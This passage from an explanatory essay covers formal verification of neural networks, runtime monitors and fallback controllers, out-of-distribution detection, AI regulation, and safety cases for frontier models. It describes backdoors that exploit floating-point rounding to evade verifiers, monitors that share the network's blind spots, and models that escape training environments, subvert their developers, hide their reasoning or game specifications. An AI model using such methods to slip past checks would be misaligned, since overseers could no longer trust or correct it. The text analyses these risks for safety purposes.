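Corrections by users are less well tested. Koh and colleagues corrected concepts by substituting the true labels, but a radiologist would first have to notice that a score was wrong. An experiment with simpler models suggests that this is a real obstacle. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues had people estimate the prices of New York apartments with a model's help, showing some people the model's formula and others only its answers. People who saw a short formula were better at predicting the model's answers. But when the model made a large mistake on an unusual apartment, people who saw its formula were worse at noticing and correcting the mistake, possibly because they had too much information to take in.

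None of the work on sparse models or Steerling-8B measured errors or harm in actual use. For a bank or hospital with tabular data, it is still sensible to try a readable model first, because it is often just as accurate and specialists can look for faults like the asthma pattern before anyone relies on it. With images, a readable model may be a few points less accurate and require a great deal of labelling. For language models, a buyer can currently choose between models that are readable in detail but too small to be useful, and models that are opaque except for named concepts in the last step.

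## Mathematical proofs about a network's behaviour

Engineers can sometimes establish what a network will do without reading its representations. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a network meets a specification for every input in a stated set D. The specification is a precise statement of what the network must or must not do, and it usually requires the output f(x) for each input x to lie in an allowed set S. Unlike testing, which tries only some inputs in D, a proof covers all of them, but it gives no information about inputs outside D.

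### A proof about two neurons

Take a network with one input and two neurons:

f(x) = ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x)

Some neural networks use ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that such a network's output never exceeds 0.1 when its input, x, is between 0.4 and 0.6. She could test a thousand values of x and find no exception, but infinitely many would remain untested.

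Instead, she can pass the whole range through the network at once, a method called interval arithmetic. The first row of the table shows the result.

| Range of x | First neuron | Second neuron | Output is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 0 | 0 to 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0 to 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

The bound of 0.2 is correct but too loose. It allows both neurons to reach 0.1 together, although the first does so only at x = 0.6 and the second only at x = 0.4. Splitting the range at 0.5 leaves one neuron at zero in each half, which proves the bound of 0.1.

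She can also avoid the split by keeping track of x. When z is between −0.1 and 0.1, ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line (z + 0.1)/2. Replacing each neuron with that line shows that the output is at most (x − 0.4)/2 + (0.6 − x)/2. The x cancels, leaving 0.1. None of this requires the engineer to know what either neuron stands for. The best current tools combine these methods, using straight-line bounds first and splitting wherever the bounds are too loose.

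### Why the problem gets hard

A ReLU neuron either passes its input on or outputs zero. When the range of inputs allows both, a verifier may have to check both cases, so n such neurons can produce 2^n combinations, or about 2 × 10^90 for 300 neurons.

Better algorithms can skip most of these combinations most of the time, but probably not always. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Nobody has found a method for any NP-complete problem that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

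The difficulty arises because ReLU networks can represent logical conditions. If 1 means true and 0 means false, then 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) equals 1 when at least one of a, b and c is true, and 0 otherwise. Combining many such expressions gives a network that checks whether a set of true-or-false choices satisfies a long list of conditions. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether any input passes such a check could also solve every logic puzzle of this kind quickly.

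Proofs are usually easier than the worst case, though. Katz and colleagues wrote a program that splits on a neuron only when other ways of resolving it have failed. Splitting on about 10% of the neurons was often enough to settle the rest.

### Turning to avoid a collision

The main test was a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid other aircraft. An earlier version looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, a lot for certified aircraft computers. Developers replaced the table with 45 small networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons and takes five numbers: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five options: "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right.

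Engineers had previously tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. By the 3/n formula, passing them all would have ruled out only failure rates above 2 in a million. Katz and colleagues instead wrote down ten properties and tried to prove that the system satisfied them.

Two of the properties state that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead. The program proved both for all 42 networks it tested. Another property limits the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The program proved this for 41 networks and ran out of time on four, after more than four and a half days of computing. It also found a network that broke a rule about which advice may follow "weak left".

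Thirty-five networks violated one property, which required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-rated option when the other aircraft is distant and slow. Their behaviour was acceptable and the specification was wrong, because the networks tend strongly to repeat their previous advice, even when that advice was to turn.

These proofs concern the networks' advice. They don't establish that the aircraft will miss each other, which also depends on whether the advised turn is the right one, how accurate the sensors are and how fast the aircraft can turn.

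### What verifiers could prove in 2026

An annual competition, VNN-COMP, gives every verification tool the same networks, properties and time limits. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part and that the main track had 16 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports eleven teams and 24 sets. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems, with a limit of 116 seconds for each problem.

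The networks had between about 100 and 138 million parameters. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. In 1,182 of these, it found a counterexample, an input on which the network breaks the rule, rather than proving that the network follows it. The tool settled every problem in one set about tiny sentence classifiers, which made up nearly a third of the total. It settled 91% of the rest.

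| What the network does | Parameters | Proved | Disproved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advises aircraft on turns (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Classifies sentences sent to chatbots | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Labels photographs (VGG16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Labels small photographs, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Labels small photographs with a transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
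| Recognises traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The table gives the winner's results for six of the sets. A network's size is a poor guide to how hard its properties are to prove. The winner proved every property of VGG16, an older image classifier, but some of those properties covered changes to only a few pixels. Transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU, and the people who set the transformer problems had removed the easy ones. The winner proved no properties of the traffic-sign networks. Even VGG16 has less than a tenth as many parameters as the Manhattan taxi network, and leading language models are larger still.

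Developers can train a network so that its properties are easier to prove, but it may then be less accurate. One network trained this way classified 83.5% of small photographs correctly. For 66.0% of the photographs, the answer was right and α,β-CROWN could prove that it would stay right if every colour value changed by up to 2 steps out of 255. When developers trained the same design to withstand changes of up to 8 steps, it classified 57.2% correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that the answer would stay right under those changes for 35.5% of the photographs.

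Most of the image problems concern only whether small changes to one photograph can change its label. A proof that they can't covers more images than anyone could test, but nearly all of them would look the same to a person. Proofs for a thousand harbour photographs would still not show how the boat network handles a boatyard. Some problems in the competition do cover every situation a system could be in. In one set, safety checks for control systems must hold in all such situations, and the winner settled all 12 problems, half of them with proofs. But these systems have only two to six inputs, whereas a small colour photograph has thousands.

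### Mistakes by the verifiers

A verifier is a program and can have bugs. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one, but the winner still gave one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the tool in fourth place gave 94.

A false proof is much harder to expose than a false counterexample. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but to expose a false proof, somebody has to find a counterexample that the tool missed. ACT, a tool that came tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 of the transformer problems, compared with the winner's 123. ACT may have a better method for such networks, or it may have a bug. The results don't show which, because the people who set these problems had removed those for which they could find a counterexample.

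The runner-up was Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code. It gave no wrong answers in the main track, though for most of its proofs the evidence for this is that no other tool found a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like to require every tool to write its proofs in a form that an independent program can check, so that nobody has to trust the tool.

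### Proofs that fail on real hardware

Verifiers usually prove properties of an ideal network that calculates with exact numbers, but real computers round. A number in the common 32-bit format has room for about 24 binary digits, so 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216. Subtracting 16,777,216 then gives 0, whereas the same calculation in the 64-bit format gives 1. The order of operations also matters, since 16,777,216 − 16,777,216 + 1 gives 1 in both formats.

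Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used this to hide a backdoor from verifiers. They took a network that recognises handwritten digits and added a neuron that calculates a sum like the one above. The result determines whether the network behaves normally or changes its answers. The network classified 98.11% of the digits correctly with one number format and 0.11% with the other.

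Researchers have also built backdoors that respond to the order in which a computer adds numbers. On a graphics processor running PyTorch, a standard software library, one network with such a backdoor got 0.11% of images right when it received them one at a time and 98.11% when it received them ten at a time. An operator who tested it in batches could approve it and then see it fail on almost every image it received individually.

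The researchers ran eight well-known verifiers on these networks. All eight detected the backdoor designed to be easiest to find but missed the ones triggered by the number format. They also missed the hardest order-based backdoor, although it never activated on any of the hardware and software the researchers tried.

Planting such a backdoor takes a dishonest developer who knows something about the buyer's computers. In an ordinary network, rounding changes the outputs only slightly and matters mainly when two answers are nearly tied. However, a verifier searches for the inputs where a network comes closest to breaking the rule, where even slight changes can matter. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that rounding differences are large enough to invalidate many existing proofs. Katz and colleagues had already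 acknowledged that their program, which also rounds, could not fully guarantee its results.

Szász and colleagues suggest that verifiers assume a specific computer that always performs the same operations in the same order, and follow that order exactly. The proof would then hold for that computer, but the operator could not use hardware that gains speed by varying the order.

Another option is to verify the program code that runs the network. Manino and colleagues tested eight tools that normally check ordinary software on 912 pieces of neural network code with known correct answers. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict for 11%, a wrong one for 3%, and none for the rest. They couldn't reliably handle more than one layer at a time. Checking the code matters because it can behave differently from the mathematical function it implements. SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), one of the test functions,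 always rises as x rises, but in 32-bit arithmetic it gives 0.9375 for x = 15 and about 0.93749994 for a slightly larger x. A proof that relied on the function always rising would be wrong about the actual program.

### Nobody can write down "pedestrian"

Even with perfect arithmetic, an engineer can prove that a network has a property only if she can state that property mathematically. To prove that a car's network recognises every pedestrian, she would need a condition on pixel values that is true of all images with a pedestrian and false of all others. Nobody knows how to write such a condition, which is why people train networks for the task.

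Researchers try to work around this by describing the set of inputs indirectly. For the sentence classifiers in the competition, they wanted every rewording of certain sentences, such as a user asking a chatbot whether it is human, to get the right label. They generated variations of each sentence, used a language model to convert each variation into 30 numbers, and took the smallest box in that space containing all of them. A proof covers every point in the box, but a new rewording may fall outside it. Some points inside may also not correspond to any sentence, so some of the 662 counterexamples may be harmless.

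Researchers took a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway from camera images and attached a second network that draws the camera's view. The combined network takes only four numbers as input: the aircraft's sideways position, the error in its heading, and two numbers for changes in the surroundings. Each of the leading tools settled all 60 problems in this set. The results hold for every scene the second network can draw, but a real camera may record something that network never draws, such as a fuel truck on the taxiway.

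Specifications are easier to write for parts of a system that work with named quantities. An engineer could have specified that the software in Uber's test car in Tempe must keep an object's earlier positions when it changes the object's label, even though nobody could have specified what counts as a pedestrian.

### Shorter proofs from better understanding

The verifiers described so far treat neurons as arithmetic operations, without considering what they represent. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) investigated whether understanding a network makes it easier to prove things about it. Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest number from a short list.

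Four numbers with 64 possible values each can form about 16.8 million lists. Running the network on all of them fully proves its accuracy and requires no understanding of how it works. This quickly becomes impractical for longer lists, since ten numbers can form more than 10^18.

The researchers found that the networks attend more to larger numbers and copy the number they attend to most. A proof can therefore cover a whole group of lists by showing which are the hardest and that the network handles those correctly, instead of checking every list separately. If three numbers are enough to define a group, there are only about 262,000 groups to check. A more detailed account of the mechanism makes even shorter proofs possible.

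These proofs guarantee a minimum accuracy, and shorter proofs tended to guarantee less. Across 102 proof strategies, however, a more faithful understanding of the network led to tighter guarantees for a given proof length. This makes proofs a stricter test of an explanation than most. An analyst can try to turn her explanation of a network into a short proof, and if she has misunderstood the mechanism, the proof will fail or guarantee very little. Two different explanations might still yield equally good proofs.

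The main obstacle was small leftover errors with no apparent pattern. Suppose an explanation leaves out 100 terms, each of which shifts the output by 0.01 up or down. If the directions are random, the shifts mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 0.1. But unless the cancellation can be proved, the proof has to allow for a total of 1. Overlapping features probably leave many such terms, and the problem gets worse with every layer. Nobody has produced a useful compact proof for a large language model.

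### Guaranteed safe AI

Proofs about a network's outputs don't cover what those outputs do in the world. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, who include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed closing this gap with three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
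- a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right

For ACAS Xu, the world model could be the equations of motion for two aircraft, with limits on how fast they can turn and on sensor error. The specification could be that the aircraft never come within 150 metres of each other. The verifier would have to check every starting position and every move the other aircraft could make.

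The guarantee can also be a probability, such as a less than one-in-a-million chance of harm per flight. The verifier can check each proposed action or plan before it is carried out, instead of analysing the network, and a simpler fallback can take over if the check fails.

One objection to such proofs is that the real world doesn't follow the model they assume. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argued that the threats people worry about most, such as engineered diseases, involve biology and human behaviour, which nobody can model precisely enough. A proof about a simplified world would then create false confidence. Before the Tempe crash, for example, someone could have proved that Uber's car was safe around all bicycles that follow their lane, as its system predicted they would. The proof would have been valid, but it wouldn't have prevented the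 crash.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can be incomplete if it explicitly represents what it leaves open. For example, it can allow for a bicycle going anywhere the bicycle could physically reach, rather than predict that the bicycle will follow its lane. The system can also keep checking whether its observations fit the model and switch to a safer mode when they don't. This makes the system more cautious, and a car that allows for every possible movement of every cyclist may hardly be able to drive in a city.

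The other major objection is that people can't write down what counts as harm. Proponents reply, in part, that they don't need to define all harm. The operator of a power grid can specify acceptable voltages and temperatures, and AI systems can help draft such specifications for experts to check. This reply seems right for power grids and aircraft, where engineers already rely on mathematical models. It is much less convincing for a chatbot, because whether its advice is harmful depends on who reads it and what they do next.

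Dalrymple went on to lead Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. The programme set out to build the three components and try them in areas such as energy and healthcare. Late in 2025 ARIA dropped plans to fund a new organisation that would have developed specialised AI for the purpose, because general-purpose models were quickly getting better at formal mathematics. The programme now concentrates on tools for writing world models and specifications and for checking proofs. The three components together don't yet appear to protect any system in routine use.

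### Proofs about code written by AI

When an AI system writes a computer program, people can verify the program instead of the network that produced it. The AI supplies the code along with a proof that the code meets a specification, and a small, well-tested program called a proof checker confirms each step. The checker rejects wrong proofs, so people don't have to rely on the AI's honesty or competence.

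*A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc et al., 2025) measured how often language models can do this, using more than 12,000 specifications in three programming languages designed for proofs. The models solved 82% of the problems in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The problems differed between languages, so these rates are not directly comparable. The results are a year old, and models have since become much better at programming and mathematics.

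The specification is still the weak point. Suppose a programmer asks for code that sorts a list and specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that specification. She also has to require that the output contain exactly the same items as the input. This omission is easy to spot, but the specification for a payment system may run to hundreds of conditions, and a model that has learned to satisfy the checker with as little work as possible may exploit a missing one.

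A bank could use this approach to have AI write its payment software and prove that no transfer creates or destroys money. It could not use it to prove that a chatbot gives customers sound advice about their savings, because the chatbot's output is the advice itself and nobody has a specification for sound advice.

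## Safeguards around a network that cannot be read, and what regulators accept

A bank that can't prove its chatbot gives sound advice can still stop it from moving more than £100 of a customer's money. The limit holds whatever the network represents internally. Similarly, engineers who use neural networks to control machines often assume that the network will sometimes fail, and surround it with simpler parts that keep a failure from doing harm.

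### Handing over to a simpler controller

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which engineers first used to try out new controllers on equipment where a mistake could be dangerous. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, adapted it to neural networks. It has three components and a rule:

1. An advanced controller, here a neural network, normally runs the machine. Nobody has to trust it.
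2. A simple controller performs less well, but engineers can check it thoroughly.
3. A runtime monitor, a separate component, watches the machine while it is in use.
4. A switching rule determines when the simple controller takes over and when the network gets control back.

Their first demonstration used a rod that swings freely from the end of a motorised arm. The controller has to balance the rod upright by turning the arm. A network with 769 parameters did this using the angles of the rod and the arm and how fast each angle was changing. The simple controller multiplied the error in each of these four numbers by a fixed factor and added the results.

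The switching rule depends on the states from which the simple controller can bring the rod back upright. Nesti and colleagues estimated this set and measured the danger with an "instability index", which is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the set. A simplified version that ignores the arm and uses made-up numbers could be (tilt/20)² + (speed/100)², with tilt in degrees and speed in degrees per second.

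| Tilt | Speed | Index | In control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 60 | 0.72 | Network |
| 16 | 70 | 1.13 | Simple controller takes over |
| 10 | 50 | 0.50 | Simple controller |
| 4 | 20 | 0.08 | Network takes over again |

The network regains control only when the index falls below 0.1, which prevents the two controllers from constantly swapping. The rule does not use the network's weights or activations. When the researchers gave the real rod a hard push, the network's response made the rod less stable, so the monitor switched to the simple controller. That controller steadied the rod, and the network then resumed control.

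The monitor also hands over control if the network's command arrives too late. In 10,000 measurements, calculating the index never took more than 0.4 microseconds. Getting a command from the network took up to 3,976 microseconds, just within the limit of 4,000. The monitor and the network ran on the same chip, but software isolated them so that a crash or cyberattack on the network's side couldn't disable the monitor.

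One very bad command could still push the rod into a state from which the simple controller can't recover it before the monitor's next check. To rule this out, the monitor would have to predict the next state instead of measuring the current one. Nesti and colleagues left out this prediction because their estimate of the safe set was cautious and the problem never arose in their experiments. They also simulated states at the edge of the set, and the simple controller recovered the rod from all of them, though they acknowledge that sampling is not an absolute guarantee.

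### A rover in a corridor

The second demonstration was closer to a real vehicle, with a small wheeled rover that had to drive along a 20-metre corridor with two turns. A network converted three lidar distances, one straight ahead and one to each side, into a speed and a turning rate. The monitor used the same distances. As the rover approached an obstacle, the safe controller limited its speed to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1 metre per second, and finally stopped it until a person allowed it to continue.

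Nesti and colleagues drove the rover at a wall at close to its top speed of about 3 metres per second, and it stopped in time. When they threw a cardboard box in front of it, the monitor triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds, the interval between lidar readings. At top speed, the rover would travel 30 centimetres in that time before it began to brake. They also imitated a cyberattack by doubling the network's speed commands. The rover weaved more than usual, but the safe controller slowed it near the walls, and it reached the end of the course.

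The side safety margins were deliberately small because the corridor was only about two metres wide, and larger margins would have caused many unnecessary stops. Any operator faces this trade-off, because a monitor that stops the machine too often makes the machine useless, and people may then switch the monitor off.

These were example runs, and Nesti and colleagues report no failure rates. The tests also used dangers that the monitor was designed to detect. Both the network and the monitor might fail to detect a glass door, because they relied on the same lidar and laser light can pass through glass.

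### Familiar conditions and unfamiliar inputs

One safeguard against unfamiliar inputs is to restrict a network to listed conditions, which engineers call its operational design domain. A taxi company might allow its driverless cars only on mapped streets and in good weather, and a hospital might accept images only from the scanner models on which it tested its software. This works for conditions that someone has named and can measure, but the boat network's developer would have excluded boatyards only if she had already suspected they were a problem.

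Detectors of unfamiliar inputs are meant to cover the rest. A typical detector uses the network's outputs or activations to score how familiar an input seems, and raises an alarm if the score falls below a threshold. Xu, Chen and colleagues tested such detectors on ordinary photographs in *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement* (2024). With a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of familiar images, their method missed about 17% of images very different from the training data and about 60% of images showing new objects that resembled familiar ones. Newer methods may do better.

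At a false-alarm rate of 5%, a car that processes ten images a second would have a false alarm every two seconds on average. Its engineers could wait for several alarms in a row, which would slow the response, or make the detector less sensitive, so that it misses more. Many detectors also depend on the network's own representations. If the boat network has learned to detect only water, it may represent a harbour without boats in the same way as its training images, so the detector would not flag it.

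### When the monitor misses the same things

Suppose a vehicle's network fails dangerously once in 1,000 hours, and its monitor misses one failure in 100. If the monitor is equally likely to miss any kind of failure, an undetected failure happens once in 100,000 hours. But if half of the network's failures have a cause, such as glass, that also prevents the monitor from detecting them, the monitor misses all of those and 1% of the others, or 50.5% in total. An undetected failure then happens about once in 2,000 hours.

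In general, if the network fails at a rate r, a share c of its failures also makes the monitor unable to detect them, and the monitor misses a fraction m of the rest, the rate of undetected failures is r × [c + (1 − c) × m].

| Share of failures with a shared cause | Hours between undetected failures |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100,000 |
| 1% | about 50,000 |
| 10% | about 9,200 |
| 50% | about 2,000 |

Even a 1% share doubles the rate. With a 50% share, improving the monitor's performance on the other failures barely lowers the rate. If the monitor missed only one in 1,000 of them, the combined rate would still be about one failure in 2,000 hours.

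An operator can't easily find out which row applies to her. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses at most one failure in 100, she would have to see it catch about 300 in a row, by the same 3/n formula. At one failure per 1,000 hours, this takes 300,000 hours, as long as it would take to demonstrate the combined rate directly. She can save time by provoking failures, as the researchers did with the cardboard box, but only those she has thought of.

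Engineers try to keep the monitor from failing at the same time as the network by giving it different sensors and a different method. Volvo's emergency braking could have served as such a monitor in Tempe if it had worked alongside Uber's system.

### Stopping a car and stopping a chatbot

A slow-moving car can usually brake to a halt without much danger, and its engineers can express the relevant risks as distances and times. If a monitor can detect a solid object ahead, they don't need to know whether the network has recognised a pedestrian. Stopping isn't always safe, though. A car shouldn't stop on a railway crossing, and an aircraft needs a second controller that can keep it flying.

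A chatbot that answers questions on any subject has no comparable fallback. It can refuse to answer, but that may harm someone who needs to know what to do about an overdose. The switching rule is an even bigger problem, because nobody can write a formula for how close an answer is to being harmful. So the monitor usually has to be another network, which people also understand poorly. If both networks learned the same outdated drug dose from similar texts, the monitor will approve the chatbot's mistake.

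Stopping a language model is more useful when it works as an agent, because much of the danger comes from its actions. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI uses classifiers that read a model's activations at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and any available written reasoning. The system adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. It relies partly on reading the network, but developers can use such classifiers without understanding the whole network.

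OpenAI aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If the concern was a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff had to pause the activity unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. An agent that writes 50 tokens a second can write 90,000 tokens in half an hour. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that OpenAI has since built a "Control Room" that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop command. This is much faster, but a person or a monitoring system must still notice the problem first, and halting the model doesn't undo what it has already done, such as deleting a file.

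OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of safeguards, so that no single one has to work every time. The company now thinks frontier models (the most capable ones) should train without live internet access, and it uses teams of its strongest models to try to break out of the training environment. These tests can reveal weaknesses without anyone understanding the models, but a more capable model might find an escape route the testers missed.

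### What regulators ask to see

Aviation authorities have long had to approve software that nobody can test to a failure rate of one in a billion hours. For ordinary software, they accept evidence of a careful process, in which engineers trace each requirement to the code that implements it and to tests of that code. A neural network doesn't fit this process, because no particular weight implements a requirement.

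The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed a substitute called learning assurance. Its 2024 guidance covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. A manufacturer must define the operating conditions, show that its data represent them, document the training, and test the network on separate data. It must then test the network again in the form that will run on the aircraft. In November 2025 EASA proposed more detailed specifications based on this work.

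EASA also wants explanations that are useful to developers, pilots and accident investigators, so it does consider a network's internals. But it accepts in its guidance that people may not be able to understand those internals well enough, and it allows manufacturers to address the remaining risk by other means, such as monitoring or a backup system.

The EU's AI Act leaves aircraft mostly to aviation law, but it sets rules for other high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess credit. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The provider's instructions must state the system's accuracy and any known circumstances that could create risks. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. It lists backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve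 robustness, so a Simplex system could help a provider comply.

Neither article expressly requires a provider to know what its network represents. Article 13 could be read more strictly, since "interpret" might mean understanding why the system gave an answer, but a bank could argue that Shapley values and clear instructions are enough. The rules also don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in July postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

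The US FDA lets medical device manufacturers get approval for changes in advance. A manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes, the methods for making and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. Suppose a company plans to retrain its breast-screening network on images from a new scanner. Its plan could require the new version to find at least as many cancers as the old one on a fixed set of mammograms, without more false alarms. If the new version passes, the company can release it without another application.

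| Rule | Main evidence | Knowledge of internal representations |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's learning assurance | Data, training process, tests and operating limits | Partly, through explanations for those who need them |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Instructions and interpretable output | Not expressly required |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Accuracy, robustness and security | Not required |
| FDA change plans | Planned changes, test methods and pass marks | Not required |

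Regulators can check this kind of evidence today, whereas a rule requiring full understanding would exclude nearly every large network, including those supported by good trials. But the tests can miss faults. A network that detects chest tubes instead of collapsed lungs could still pass, and retraining can introduce a fault that the tests agreed in an FDA plan don't cover. Devices with no reported clinical validation have a higher recall rate, so requiring better tests may be more urgent than requiring an understanding of how the network works internally.

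### Arguing that a system is safe

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, point out that safety-critical industries used such arguments long before AI developers took an interest. A hospital's safety case might start with the claim that the network that reads its X-rays is acceptably safe for the hospital's own patients. The hospital could support this by arguing that the network performed well in a local trial, that the software rejects images from untested scanners, and that staff will notice if performance declines. Critics can attack any of these claims, or argue that together they don't support the conclusion.

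A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. In an official review published in 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case was riddled with errors. The people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades.

Anthropic has published sketches of possible safety-case arguments for AI. It thinks a mathematical guarantee of safety in the real world is probably infeasible, but that a safety case should ideally put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. There is no agreed way to calculate such a limit for a frontier model.

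On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful actions. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI calls this goal an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make such arguments as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

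The proposal expects developers to review the training data, penalise models for exploiting flaws in tests, and track whether models recognise when someone is testing them, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Automated graders shouldn't see a model's written reasoning, so that the model doesn't learn to hide its intentions. Developers should also keep records of agents' activity that nobody can alter. The guidelines cover only training, not the use of finished models.

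OpenAI has proposed that several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each be able to veto a training run, IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The run would also pause automatically if nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi calls the full proposal a good list but doubts that completing it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also wants a model's attempt to do something harmful to count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. This seems right, because a blocked attempt is evidence about the model, and the next one may get past the safeguard.

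### Which claims depend on unread internals

Some claims in such a safety case concern only the model's surroundings, such as whether its training environment is cut off from the internet. Engineers can check these without knowing anything about the model's representations. Claims about what a model would do in new circumstances are harder to support. In November 2026 OpenAI engaged Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, to assess four claims about subversion, meaning covert action against the developers' intentions. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reproduces the four claims.

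| Claim | Evidence from outside the network | What remains uncertain without reading it |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not encourage subversion | Training data, rewards and interventions | What the model learned from them |
| Demanding tests do not bring out subversion | Test results | Whether the model behaved well because it recognised the tests |
| Models have not attempted subversion in internal use | Records of activity and alerts | Whether any attempts went unnoticed |
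| Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | Detection rates for known cases | Whether the model can plan without writing its reasoning down |

The records that seem to settle the first claim can mislead. For example, GPT-4o learned much worse behaviour from training on bad car advice. The third claim depends heavily on the fourth, because a lack of alerts is reassuring only if the monitors would have noticed an attempt.

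Interpretability tools could strengthen these arguments even without a complete account of the network. Researchers can suppress a model's representation of being tested and see whether it still behaves well, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI has also engaged Goodfire to analyse models' internals during training. If Goodfire's tools find signs of subversion, that would be good evidence against the second claim, while finding none would be weaker evidence for it.

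The value of these safeguards also depends on who can disagree with OpenAI. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. thezvi welcomes the arrangement but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that Altman had promised. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed, write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that their dismissals have left former colleagues afraid to raise concerns and work openly with outside experts. Wang had co-led the company's safety-case programme. This is the researchers' own account, but if they are right, the people best placed to find a flaw in a safety case may be reluctant to point it out.

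OpenAI's leaders have proposed that companies should demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models pass each agreed level of capability, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). At the first level, the criteria would focus on monitorability, which OpenAI has found to decline as models become more capable. The levels would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, and the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.
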